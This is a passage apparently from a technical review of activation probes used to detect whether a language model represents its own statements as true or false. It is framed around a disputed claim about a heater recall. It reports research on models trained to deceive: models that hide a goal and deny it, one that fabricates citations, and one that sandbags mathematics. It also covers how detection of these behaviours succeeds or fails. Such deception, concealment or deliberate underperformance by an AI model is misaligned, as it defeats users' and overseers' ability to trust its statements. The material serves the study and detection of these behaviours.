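Bürger and colleagues concluded that truth occupies a subspace of at least two dimensions, spanned by t_G and t_P. To count the dimensions, they averaged the activations of true and false statements separately in each dataset and looked for the main directions in which these averages varied. For plain statements, one direction explained about 60 per cent of the variation. When they added negated statements, two directions together explained more than 60 per cent and matched t_G and t_P almost exactly. Adding German translations and statements with "and" or "or" produced no significant third direction.

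"Truth is Universal" called its two-dimensional truth subspace universal because it appeared in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. But the paper examined only one layer per model, for example layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B, 14 in LLaMA2-13B, 13 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Gemma-7B. Poulis and colleagues argue that layer 12 falls where the model is shifting from representing polarity to representing truth, so the subspace reflects "a stage of transition in the model's processing" rather than a universal property.

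The measurements don't conflict. Bürger and colleagues claimed universality across models and kinds of statement, and didn't compare layers. At layer 12, they found that the direction from plain statements failed to separate true negated statements from false ones, as the formula predicts when t_G and t_P are about equally strong. Poulis and colleagues found that the two were about equally strong at the same layer in Llama-3.1-8B, a later release than LLaMA3-8B. They object to treating t_P as a lasting part of how models represent truth. They don't dispute that a general direction exists, and in their data it becomes more prominent in the middle layers.

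An expert can also find t_G at layer 12 by training on both plain and negated statements. When Bürger and colleagues did this, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Whether layer 12 is a good choice therefore depends on the training set, so an expert can't defend her choice of layer without considering what she trained on.

The best layer also varies with the kind of statement when the training data include negations. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on general facts. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy on these test statements peaked at layer 16, two layers deeper than for simple statements. In Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of a probe designed to separate truth from polarity levelled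 off at a high value from layer 21, but that of ordinary logistic regression fluctuated between layers.

### Instructions and context

Published probes often use bare statements, but the heater claim came in a conversation. An expert could give the model the original exchange, the statement alone, or the statement with a question about whether it is correct. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with a template that puts "Is the following correct?" before each one and "Answer:" after it.

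For tasks F0 to F2 in Llama-3.1-8B, the truth directions from bare statements were almost at right angles to those from the question format. Probes trained on bare statements performed much worse on F0 and F1 at certain layers when applied to the question format. The arithmetic probes also lost accuracy, but did not collapse. Different wordings of the question produced similar directions, so the main difference was between asking the model to judge a statement and merely showing it the statement.

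The two formats end in different tokens, a full stop and a colon, and that difference alone could have changed the activations. Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon with a full stop and got consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge. They also tried a meaningless opening of equal length, "Green table running bright", and the directions emerged across layers much as they did for bare statements. A neutral instruction to read the sentence changed the directions but didn't reproduce the question's effect on how probes transferred between tasks.

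That effect sometimes helped. At layer 25, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to factual statements without a question, but reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, probes trained on other tasks showed the clearest gains, so an expert can't assume that a question will help in the shop's model.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied another kind of context by placing premises before the statement. Premises irrelevant to the statement's truth often changed the probe's output, and the type of error depended on the layer, the model and the data. In the heater case, the customer's question and the shop's standing instructions to its assistant are context of this kind, so a layer that does well on isolated sentences may do worse on the actual conversation.

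### Rules for choosing a layer

If both experts had to choose the layer by the same rule, neither could pick one for the verdict it gives. Several such rules are in use, but most would fail to detect the reversal if the experts applied them only to plain statements.

Marks and Tegmark chose layers by causal patching, which shows where a model holds information that affects its answer. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and had the model continue with "TRUE" or "FALSE". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the claim true. For each token and layer, they copied the activation from the second run into the first and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Copying activations at the end of the statement had a strong effect over a range of layers, and they chose the last of these, layer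 15.

This rule selects activations that the model uses, and taking the last layer of the range makes choosing an early, reversed layer less likely. But a strong effect on plain statements doesn't show what happens in statements with "not", because an association between a city and a country could also push the answer towards "TRUE". The rule also doesn't always give a clear answer. In the 70B version of the model, the end of the statement carried this information for cities but not for translations from Spanish.

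Bürger and colleagues chose a layer using the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, which compares the distance between true and false statements with the spread inside each group. Suppose one number in the activation is 3 and 5 for two true statements, and 0 and 2 for two false ones. The group averages, 4 and 1, are each 1.5 from the overall average of 2.5, so the between-class variance is 1.5², or 2.25. Each value is 1 from its group's average, so the within-class variance is 1 and the ratio is 2.25. They averaged this ratio over all the numbers in the activation and chose the layer where it was highest across several datasets.

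Swapping the labels "true" and "false" in the example would leave the ratio at 2.25. A layer where plain and negated statements separate in opposite directions can therefore have a high ratio for both kinds. Choosing a layer by this ratio may even favour the transition that Poulis and colleagues describe, because t_G and t_P both help to separate plain statements, and the ratio will be high where both are strong. Pooling equal numbers of plain and negated statements before computing the ratio would expose the problem, because the contributions of t_P to the two group averages would cancel and only t_G would keep the groups apart. Poulis and colleagues also found that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, so the experts would still have to agree on which statements to use.

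Choosing the layer with the best validation score is simpler, but scores on plain statements barely differ between layers, since probes are nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. Differences in the third decimal place could decide between a reversed layer and a sound one, and a rule that takes the earliest nearly perfect layer would pick a reversed one. If the validation set had equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the reversed probes would get about half the answers wrong and would not be chosen. Of these rules, validating on both kinds of statement is the most direct way to catch the reversal, because it measures the error itself.

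*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.938 at the best layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for a truth direction that needed no training. To allow for the choice of layer, the paper compares this result with a permutation test, which uses scrambled labels to show what chance can produce. With scrambled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.588, and only 5 per cent of results exceeded 0.664. The test rules out probes that look good only because of the search over layers, but a reversed probe would still pass it on plain statements, because such a probe has found a real pattern.

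Experts could also avoid choosing a layer by putting the scores from all layers on a common scale and averaging them. In Llama-3.1-8B, only seven of the 32 layers fall in the reversed range, so the sounder later layers would probably outweigh them. But the average would hide disagreement between layers, and an expert who averaged only layers 4 to 12 would still get mostly reversed scores. If experts reported the verdict and the AUROC on negated statements at every layer, the court could see where the verdict changes and whether the probes work there.

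### Scoring a claim and its negation

A probe whose verdicts are reversed on statements containing "not" tends to give a statement and its negation the same verdict. If a heater was recalled, such a probe, trained on statements without "not", would probably label both "This heater has been recalled" and "This heater has not been recalled" as true. An expert can look for these contradictions without knowing which sentence is correct.

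Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, developed measures for this. They started from contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that trains a probe without truth labels. CCS adds "Yes" and "No" to each statement and looks for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities close to 1 and 0, in either order. Sadiekh and colleagues then compared the probabilities for pairs of opposed statements. Their contradiction index is

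CI = p(A, Yes) × p(B, Yes) + p(A, No) × p(B, No)

where A and B are the opposed statements and p is the probe's output. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 for A and 0.14 for B, and "No" the remainder in each case, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. If the probabilities for "Yes" are 0.85 and 0.88, the index is about 0.77, because the probe accepts both statements. A second measure, polar consistency, turns negative when the probe prefers A with one suffix and B with the other.

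They applied the measures to every layer of 16 models, using harmful and harmless statements about social groups instead of factual claims. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 52.4 per cent of layers separated the two kinds with at least 62.5 per cent accuracy, and 28 per cent reached 75 per cent. In smaller models, the shares were 19 and 1.6 per cent. Many layers were therefore of little use even in the larger models, though harmfulness may be harder to detect than the location of a city.

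To check that the measures responded to meaning, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the nonsense word "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.322 on average, whereas direct negations and freely worded opposites differed by only 0.073. So the measures depended much more on the presence of a real negation than on how the opposition was phrased.

However, a consistent probe can still give the wrong verdict. In one of their worked examples, a probe that prefers every harmful statement has an index of 0.20, close to the 0.17 of a probe that prefers every harmless one. In the heater case, a high index would be a good reason to reject a layer, but a low one would not rule out that the probe has true and false reversed.

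### When layers agree

The choice of layer often matters much less than the reversal suggests. Marks and Tegmark reported that the patterns in their visualizations depended little on the layer, from early-middle to late-middle layers. Poulis and colleagues found that for F0 to F3, probes from late layers point in similar directions, while those from early layers differ more. This convergence was weaker for arithmetic and the harder counting tasks.

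Older work with "quirky" models also supports probing the middle layers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually identified the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. This experiment is closer to the heater case than most are, because both ask whether a model that gave a false answer represented the true one. But these models were trained to err on a clear cue, and a shop assistant's false claim may have a different cause.

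These results make it harder to justify using an early layer without a specific reason. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* rejects layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B as unusually early, and the results give that suspicion some support, although the layers where Llama-3.1-8B reverses may not match those of a much larger model.

Agreement between neighbouring layers is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the shop's model behaved like Llama-3.1-8B, an expert who chose layer 7 could repeat her analysis at every layer from 4 to 10 and get "represented as true" seven times. She could present this as a robustness check, but all seven probes would share an error. A check at layer 20 would be more likely to reveal the error.

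## Experiments on the choice of token position

Two experts who agree on the layer still have to decide which token's activation to read. Later words can't affect an earlier token's activation, so the activation at "not" is identical in "This heater has not been recalled" and "This heater has not been discontinued". A score taken there therefore can't be specific to the recall claim.

The problem is clearest at the last token of the customer's question, before the assistant has answered. The activation there is the same whether the assistant goes on to confirm the recall or deny it, so a probe would give both answers the same verdict even though they contradict each other. Its score may still indicate whether the model is likely to be able to answer correctly, but not whether the answer it gives is true.

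### The heater sentence, token by token

Suppose a linear probe gives the seven tokens of the heater sentence these invented scores, where higher means true and the threshold is 0: "This" 0.8, "heater" 0.7, "has" 0.6, "not" 0.9, "been" 0.8, "recalled" −2.4 and the full stop −0.3. The verdict then depends on which token is chosen or how the scores are combined.

| Rule | Tokens that decide the score | Score | Verdict |
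|---|---|---|---|
| One token, before the claim is complete | "not" | 0.9 | Represented as true |
| One token, where the claim becomes complete | "recalled" | −2.4 | Represented as false |
| Last token | Full stop | −0.3 | Represented as false |
| Mean over the sentence | All seven | 0.16 | Represented as true |
| Mean without the last five tokens | "This", "heater" | 0.75 | Represented as true |
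| Maximum | "not" | 0.9 | Represented as true |

The mean obscures the strongest signal in the sentence, one very negative score, because five mildly positive scores outweigh it. A longer answer makes this worse. If the assistant adds "You can order it today with free delivery." and its nine tokens each score 0.5, the mean rises to 0.35, although the recall claim hasn't changed. Averaging the activations before scoring wouldn't help, since a linear probe gives the same number either way.

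The maximum can pick out a single strong token, but which one depends on the sign of the probe. Training the same probe to give false statements the higher score would multiply every number by −1. The maximum would then be 2.4, at "recalled", and the verdict would be "represented as false". Reversing the sign does not change the verdict if the score comes from a single token position or a mean and the threshold is 0.

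Leaving out the last five tokens makes more sense for a long response than for this sentence, where it leaves only "This" and "heater". Those tokens might reflect an intention to mislead but can't reflect the claim itself. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, one earlier method used the rule to measure honesty while the model was still producing its response. Descriptions of the rule also differ. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes a probe trained on every token of a factual response except the last five. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe what seems to be the same probe, but in their version the last five words are cut and the probe is trained on the last five tokens of what remains.

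An expert could also read the end-of-turn token, which closes the assistant's message. Its activation can draw on the whole conversation so far, but reading it gives only one score for a message that may contain several claims, some true and some false. The evidence for using this position is indirect. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines a method that turns activations into written descriptions. In Liars' Bench, a collection of conversations for testing lie detectors, the evidence of deception is spread over the system prompt, the earlier turns and the final answer. The paper reports that a boundary position in the conversation can sometimes yield a description of that evidence.

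### Exact answer tokens

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed case for probing the tokens that contain the answer. They had four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets, with no set answer length. They labelled each answer correct or wrong and trained linear probes to predict the label from different tokens, using validation data to choose the best layer for each token.

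They define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". The table gives the AUROC for two of the models on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), pronoun questions (Winobias) and mathematics.

| Token read | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Winobias | Llama 3, Math |
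|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Second-last of answer | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last of answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Probing at the exact answer token worked best in all six columns, but its lead over the last token ranged from 0.02 to 0.18. For Mistral on TriviaQA, probing at the end of the question, before the model had answered, worked better than probing at the end of the answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. The signal weakened as the answer went on, peaked at the exact answer and rose again, less strongly, near the end.

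The models are now old, but later work such as *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) still focuses on exact answer tokens. Most of the models' errors on these datasets are probably honest mistakes rather than lies, so the results don't show that the same token is best for detecting a claim the model represents as false.

It is also unclear which token in the heater sentence is the exact answer. Deleting "not" would make the claim correct, so one expert could choose "not" and argue that its activation already draws on the customer's question about a recall. An opposing expert could choose "recalled", where the claim is complete. Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the last token of the exact answer, which supports choosing "recalled" if the exact answer is "not been recalled", but "not" if the exact answer is only that word. They used a language model to find the exact answers,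 so experts who copied the method would also have to agree on the model and its prompt.

### Reading every token

A probe can examine every token if nobody knows in advance which one matters. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) divide a statement into a part that can't yet be true or false, such as "The city of Riga is in", and the part that determines whether it is true, "Latvia". They argue that probes trained on the last token rely on the model carrying the signal from "Latvia" to the full stop, which it may not do.

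They also object to classifying every statement as "true" or "false", because a model may have no information either way. To represent this case, they wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their datasets contain plain and negated statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

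Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad treat each sentence as a bag of activations with one label. For the "true" class, they assume that at least one token in a true statement carries a truth signal. A first classifier finds the highest-scoring tokens, and the method keeps those in the part of the sentence that determines whether the claim is true. A second classifier then learns to separate these tokens from all others. They repeat this for "false" and "neither" and combine the three classifiers.

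The method has to allow for the dilution that affected the mean in the heater example. If one token in a sentence of n tokens carries the signal and counts as +1, and all the others count as −1, the average is

(2 − n)/n

The average is −0.71 for a sentence of 7 tokens and −0.88 for one of 16, so longer sentences are harder to tell by their average from a sentence with no signal.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared their method with four probes trained on the last token. They tested each probe on the last token alone and then on the whole sentence, taking the class with the highest score at any token. All four did worse on the whole sentence, while their method did about equally well on both. It also outperformed the strongest of the four, a support vector machine with the same three classes, in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset.

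In one of their examples, the verdict changed with token position while the layer, probe and training data stayed the same. They placed a false statement about a city inside a longer text that ended in a question, and applied a difference-of-means probe to layer 13 of Llama-3-8B. The probe gave 0.39 at the statement's full stop, a correct verdict of "false", and 0.95 at the closing question mark, an incorrect verdict of "true".

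A third class would be useful in the heater case because the shop's model may never have received information about the recall, and a two-way probe would still have to return "true" or "false". However, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used short sentences outside conversations, and their training method requires the position where each claim becomes complete. That position is easy to mark in a template but harder to mark in a real customer-service answer.

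*Try training token-level probes*, an online forum post, reports a smaller experiment with labels for individual tokens. It used layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and about 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. Probes trained on the mean over tokens did about as well as probes trained on the last token. A probe trained on all tokens, each given its sentence's label, did badly because the early words carry no information about how the sentence will end.

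For a fourth probe, a language model marked the tokens that made each wrong answer false. The probe trained on these marks usually gave high scores only to the words that made the answer false, though it failed on some city names. It also classified whole sentences better than the mean probe, despite being trained on 114 statements instead of more than 600. According to the post, luck may explain the difference because the two probes had different test sets. The token-level probe also did not transfer well to statements in another format. Even perfect labels would not solve the problem of word order. In "The human heart has two chambers", no probe can detect at "two" that the number is wrong, because the model has not yet reached "chambers".

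No single rule for pooling a text's tokens into one score performs best in every comparison. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared the last token, the average and all tokens in Llama-3.3-70B, and chose the average because it gave the best AUROC across different kinds of truth data. But it had already used the average to select the five best layers, which may have favoured that rule. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, taking the maximum over tokens was worse than using the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. That probe had learned its direction at the last token, so the result shows that the direction doesn't transfer well to other tokens. It doesn't show how well the maximum would work for a probe trained on every token.

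Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token instead of following a fixed rule. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses non-negative weights that sum to one, so a decisive word can count for more than the words around it. The expert no longer chooses a token by hand, but the weights depend on her training data.

### Asking the model whether it lied

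An expert can add a question such as "Did you lie in the last message?" after the original answer and read the activation at the model's "Yes" or "No" instead of at a token in that answer. The new token comes after the complete claim and always has the same role, so the expert doesn't have to find the decisive word in a long answer. But the activation comes from an exchange the customer never had with the model, and it may reflect how the model responds to an accusation as well as what it represented during the original answer.

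Cooney and colleagues call their version the Did-You-Lie probe. They trained it on conversations in which the model said where a famous city is, after being told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They removed honest answers followed by a false confession, so every "Yes" in the training data marked a lie, while a "No" could follow either a lie or an honest answer. If the shop's model answered "Yes", the probe might detect little more than the word itself.

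They compared the Did-You-Lie probe with a deception probe that averages its scores over the assistant's message. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a probe flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 0.5. On trivia questions where the model was prompted to lie, the median was 0.85 for the averaging probe and 0.81 for the Did-You-Lie probe.

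The order reversed on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to conceal something. One model, for example, used feminine word forms when translating into French for a user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief. The averaging probe fell to 0.52 and the Did-You-Lie probe to 0.65. But both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75, so the Did-You-Lie probe's advantage probably came mostly from where the thresholds fell, not from a better ranking of lies and honest answers.

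The two probes also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate token position. *Telling FIBS* has the same limitation, because it compares the Did-You-Lie probe with one that needs no added question but was trained on 163,016 transcripts of many kinds.

Researchers also have to choose how to word the question. Cooney and colleagues tried several versions, and "did you lie?" worked best. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a variant that asks "Was your last response deceptive?" and fills in "No" as the model's answer. This keeps the answer word constant, but the probe then reads a denial that the model may not have given itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* found that follow-up probes can also fail when the model is playing a role.

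### The turn of the conversation

Even with the same question and token, the result can depend on when in the conversation the expert asks. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, supplied both answers to each, and read the activation at "Yes" or "No". They trained a logistic regression on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to separate correct from incorrect answers.

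They then repeated the test at successive points in a conversation. Their measure is

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer)

If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −0.5 and 1.5, the question adds −2, and the probe ranks the wrong answer higher.

In one conversation, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. Testing the probe only on general facts would therefore have missed the change. The reversal appeared in most layers where the probe could detect factuality at all, from about a third of the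 way through the model.

An instruction that today is "opposite day", followed by a few reversed answers, was enough to reverse an ordinary probe's scores. To rule this out as the cause of the reversals in the longer conversations, Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day examples in the training data for their main probes, but the scores still reversed.

They interpret the change as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. When they had the model play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. The model's answers also changed, and its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 per cent with no preceding conversation to 0 per cent after the conversation.

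In the heater case, one expert could test the recall claim in an empty conversation and find "represented as false", while the other could test it in the original exchange and find "represented as true". The first test measures what the model represents when it has no role to play, and the second measures what it represented while serving the customer. The second is more relevant to the dispute, but a lawyer could argue that relying on it would let a model's role excuse a false statement.

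An ordinary sales conversation may not produce such a large change. Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations, most of them unusual, and the effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. They also could not rule out that asking the question changes the representation. The scores in the chakra conversation moved partway back when they added a turn in which the user asked the model to review its answers and the model criticised them. If the customer had asked "Are you sure?", reading the activations after that message might give an expert a different verdict from reading them before it.

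## Experiments on probe type and training data

Two experts who read the same activation can still disagree because they fitted different types of probe or trained them on different statements. In most comparisons the training data matter more than the probe type, though on a single test the probe type can determine whether a probe works at all.

### Four ways to fit a probe

Logistic regression and difference of means both produce a score of the form w·h + b, but they can give very different weights. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is the sum of a truth signal (+1 for true, −1 for false) and a nuisance, such as the statement's length (+3 or −3). The second is the nuisance alone. True statements then have activations (4, 3) or (−2, −3), and false ones have (2, 3) or (−4, −3).

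The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference-of-means probe has weights (2, 0) and does not use the second number. It scores the true statements 8 and −4 and the false ones 4 and −8, so a threshold of 0 misclassifies one true statement and one false one. Logistic regression can find weights proportional to (1, −1), which subtract the nuisance and classify all four statements correctly.

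However, a correction that works on one topic may fail on another. Linear discriminant analysis takes the difference of means and adjusts it for how the activation's dimensions vary together. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, this adjustment made probes more accurate on the kind of statement they were trained on but less accurate on other kinds.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method behind Sadiekh and colleagues' measures, fits the probe to pairs of opposed statements. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two members of a pair, the penalty for the pair is

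(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes outputs that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes uncertain outputs, since 0.5 and 0.5 would otherwise receive no penalty. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 receive a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 receive 0.25. The method is attractive because it doesn't need human labels, and a probe trained on those may learn what people would label as correct rather than what the model represents as correct. But the formula doesn't refer to truth, so a probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it has a penalty of exactly 0.

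Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, applied CCS to LLaMA 30B, using simple facts and their negations. The probes reached very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. Because CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", 50 per cent is the lowest accuracy a probe can have. The researchers had rescaled the activations of plain and negated statements separately to hide the grammatical difference, but small neural networks could still distinguish the two at two of the three layers tested.

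Their objection goes beyond this experiment. Let B mean that a claim x is commonly believed. The laws of probability guarantee that

P(x and B) + P(not x, or not B) = 1

"True and commonly believed" is therefore as coherent as "true", and a method that checks only for coherence can't tell them apart.

A small neural network has the formula

score = v·max(0, Uh + c) + b

The network computes one weighted sum of the activation for each row of the matrix U, uses the maximum to replace negative sums with 0, and combines the results using v. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers each, so a network with 256 such sums has about 1.05 million adjustable numbers, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

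The extra flexibility allows the network to combine facts that the model may have kept separate. Suppose an activation contains only two facts about a statement: a is 1 if the statement links things that belong together, such as Paris and France, and n is 1 if it contains "not". The statement is true when exactly one of the two is 1. As in Marx and colleagues' example, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, but a network with two sums can compute

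max(0, a − n) + max(0, n − a) − 0.5

which is 0.5 for every true statement and −0.5 for every false one. In the heater case, such a probe could return "represented as false" because the activation contains a link between the heater and a recall, as well as the word "not". The probe, not the model, would have drawn the conclusion. A linear probe avoids this particular problem but could miss a truth signal that the model does hold in a form no flat boundary can separate.

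### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this problem in 2019, when researchers mostly used probes to study grammar. In their control tasks, each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which label. They defined a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Small neural networks learned the random labels much better than linear probes did, although the two were about equally accurate on the real task.

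To adapt the method to truth probes, a researcher could toss a coin for each city and give the resulting label to every statement about that city. If her probe predicts the labels of new statements about the same cities, it can memorize cities, and its accuracy on real labels should be trusted less. Méloux and colleagues use random networks for a similar purpose, randomizing the model instead of the labels. High selectivity would not show that a probe detects truth, because a linear probe that detects whether a statement is commonly believed could also be very selective.

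### How much the probe type matters

*Beyond Liars' Bench* compares several probe types on the same activations. The researchers trained the probes mainly on conversations with truthful and deceptive replies and tested them on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. The table gives AUROC for a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The two-direction probe separates truth from polarity, as Bürger and colleagues proposed, and the quadratic probe also uses products of pairs of activation values.

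| Probe type | Claiming to be human or AI | Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | Wrong answers in a harmful context | Denying hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Difference of means | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Two directions | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Probe type made a large difference on the first test, where logistic regression scored 0.84 and difference of means did slightly worse than guessing. On the last test, every type ranked lies and honest answers almost exactly the wrong way round. The types' average scores over all four tests and two layers ranged only from 0.41 to 0.48.

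The study also varied only the training data for the follow-up probe about whether the last response was deceptive. The probe averaged an AUROC of 0.41 when trained on the general examples, and 0.93 when trained on half of each test set and applied to the other half. The second figure is optimistic, because the probe could learn peculiarities of each set, but the gap of 0.52 is far larger than the gap between probe types.

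The ranking of probe types also depended on the model. The quadratic probe did worse than logistic regression on Mistral but beat it by about 0.05 on average on Gemma-2-27B. Since the study sampled only two depths and ran no significance tests, differences of this size are weak grounds for preferring one type.

*Telling FIBS* tests more flexible probes with much more training data. Two of its four probe types read a single token and average the results of separate probes at several layers. One uses logistic regression and the other a small neural network. The other two read many tokens and layers at once. One summarizes how the activations vary together across tokens, and the other is a small transformer, the same kind of network as the language model.

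In a test of detecting when an AI agent was working on a hidden task, the four probe types scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other on all the larger models except Kimi K3. On Kimi K3, logistic regression scored 0.89, the small neural network 0.94 and the two wider probes 0.98. Logistic regression and the small network used the same activations, so the network's greater flexibility probably accounts for the 0.05 difference between them. The wider probes also used more of the conversation, which may explain their additional 0.04.

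The wider probes also did consistently better when a hint had pushed the model away from an answer it otherwise gave every time. On politically sensitive falsehoods, all four types scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. An expert therefore has some reason to prefer a wide probe for a long conversation, but these results don't clearly favour any type for the short heater sentence.

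### Identical denials

A probe could do well on many of these tests by detecting the wording of lies. *Telling FIBS* includes a test designed to rule this out, using eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One fabricated citations when asked about AI safety. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, and kept only the denials. In one demonstration, two models gave the same denial of the same goal, but the denial was false for only one of them. The transformer probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995.

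AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.997 for five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform in mathematics. Seven of the models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes did poorly on models of this kind. They reported those earlier results as balanced accuracy instead of AUROC, so the improvement is hard to measure.

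This is encouraging for the heater case, where a lie and an honest mistake would also use the same words. However, a simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked the model a follow-up question about whether it had been truthful, then compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this comparison and 0.908 for the transformer probe.

The researchers argue that the weak result on the mathematics model isn't a failure of the probe, because the model may not have represented itself as having the goal in that conversation. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, AUROC rose to 0.93. This makes their explanation plausible, but without such a test, an expert could use the same argument to dismiss any unwelcome verdict.

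Another of the eight models had the goal of steering users who asked about computer hardware towards a fictional company, but only when its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer. It behaved normally with free-tier customers, and it denied the goal to both groups. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest denials, the probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials to enterprise customers but flagged 2 per cent of the denials to free-tier customers. One interpretation is that the free-tier role "believes" it has no such goal. For the shop's assistant, an expert would need the exact instructions in force when the customer asked about the heater, because changing one detail could change the verdict.

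### Training without negations

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes trained with truth labels. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's networks, which have three hidden layers, and trained them on plain statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. When they tested them on negated statements about science and companies, five of six did worse than chance.

Accuracy on negated scientific facts was still poor after Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to the training data. They trained new networks on all the plain statements, including those whose negations they would use in the test, and on 550 negated statements about companies. They probed only late layers, but Poulis and colleagues found the reversal in early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so that reversal may not explain the poor accuracy.

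Bürger and colleagues responded to this work by fitting their two directions to both plain and negated statements. Their classifier was 94 per cent accurate on simple statements and 95 per cent on more complex lies. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested neural-network probes on negated statements and found that negation didn't lower AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B. They also attribute the earlier failure to the trained probe and not to the model's representations, because a probe trained on negated statements could separate the true ones from the false ones.

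Levinstein and Herrmann identify a problem with training data that is harder to fix than a lack of negated statements, which are easy to add. An analyst can train only on statements she can label with confidence, and those tend to be uncontroversial. In such a set, "true" nearly coincides with "commonly believed" and "found in many textbooks", so the probe may learn one of those properties instead of truth. Disputed statements would separate these properties from truth, but the analyst can't label them reliably.

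Whether a product was recalled is a useful intermediate case because a public record gives a definite answer, but few people hold any belief about it. An expert who trained a probe on well-known facts might end up with one that detects common belief and gives no useful information about the heater. Validating the probe on more well-known facts wouldn't reveal this.

### Other topics and unfamiliar wording

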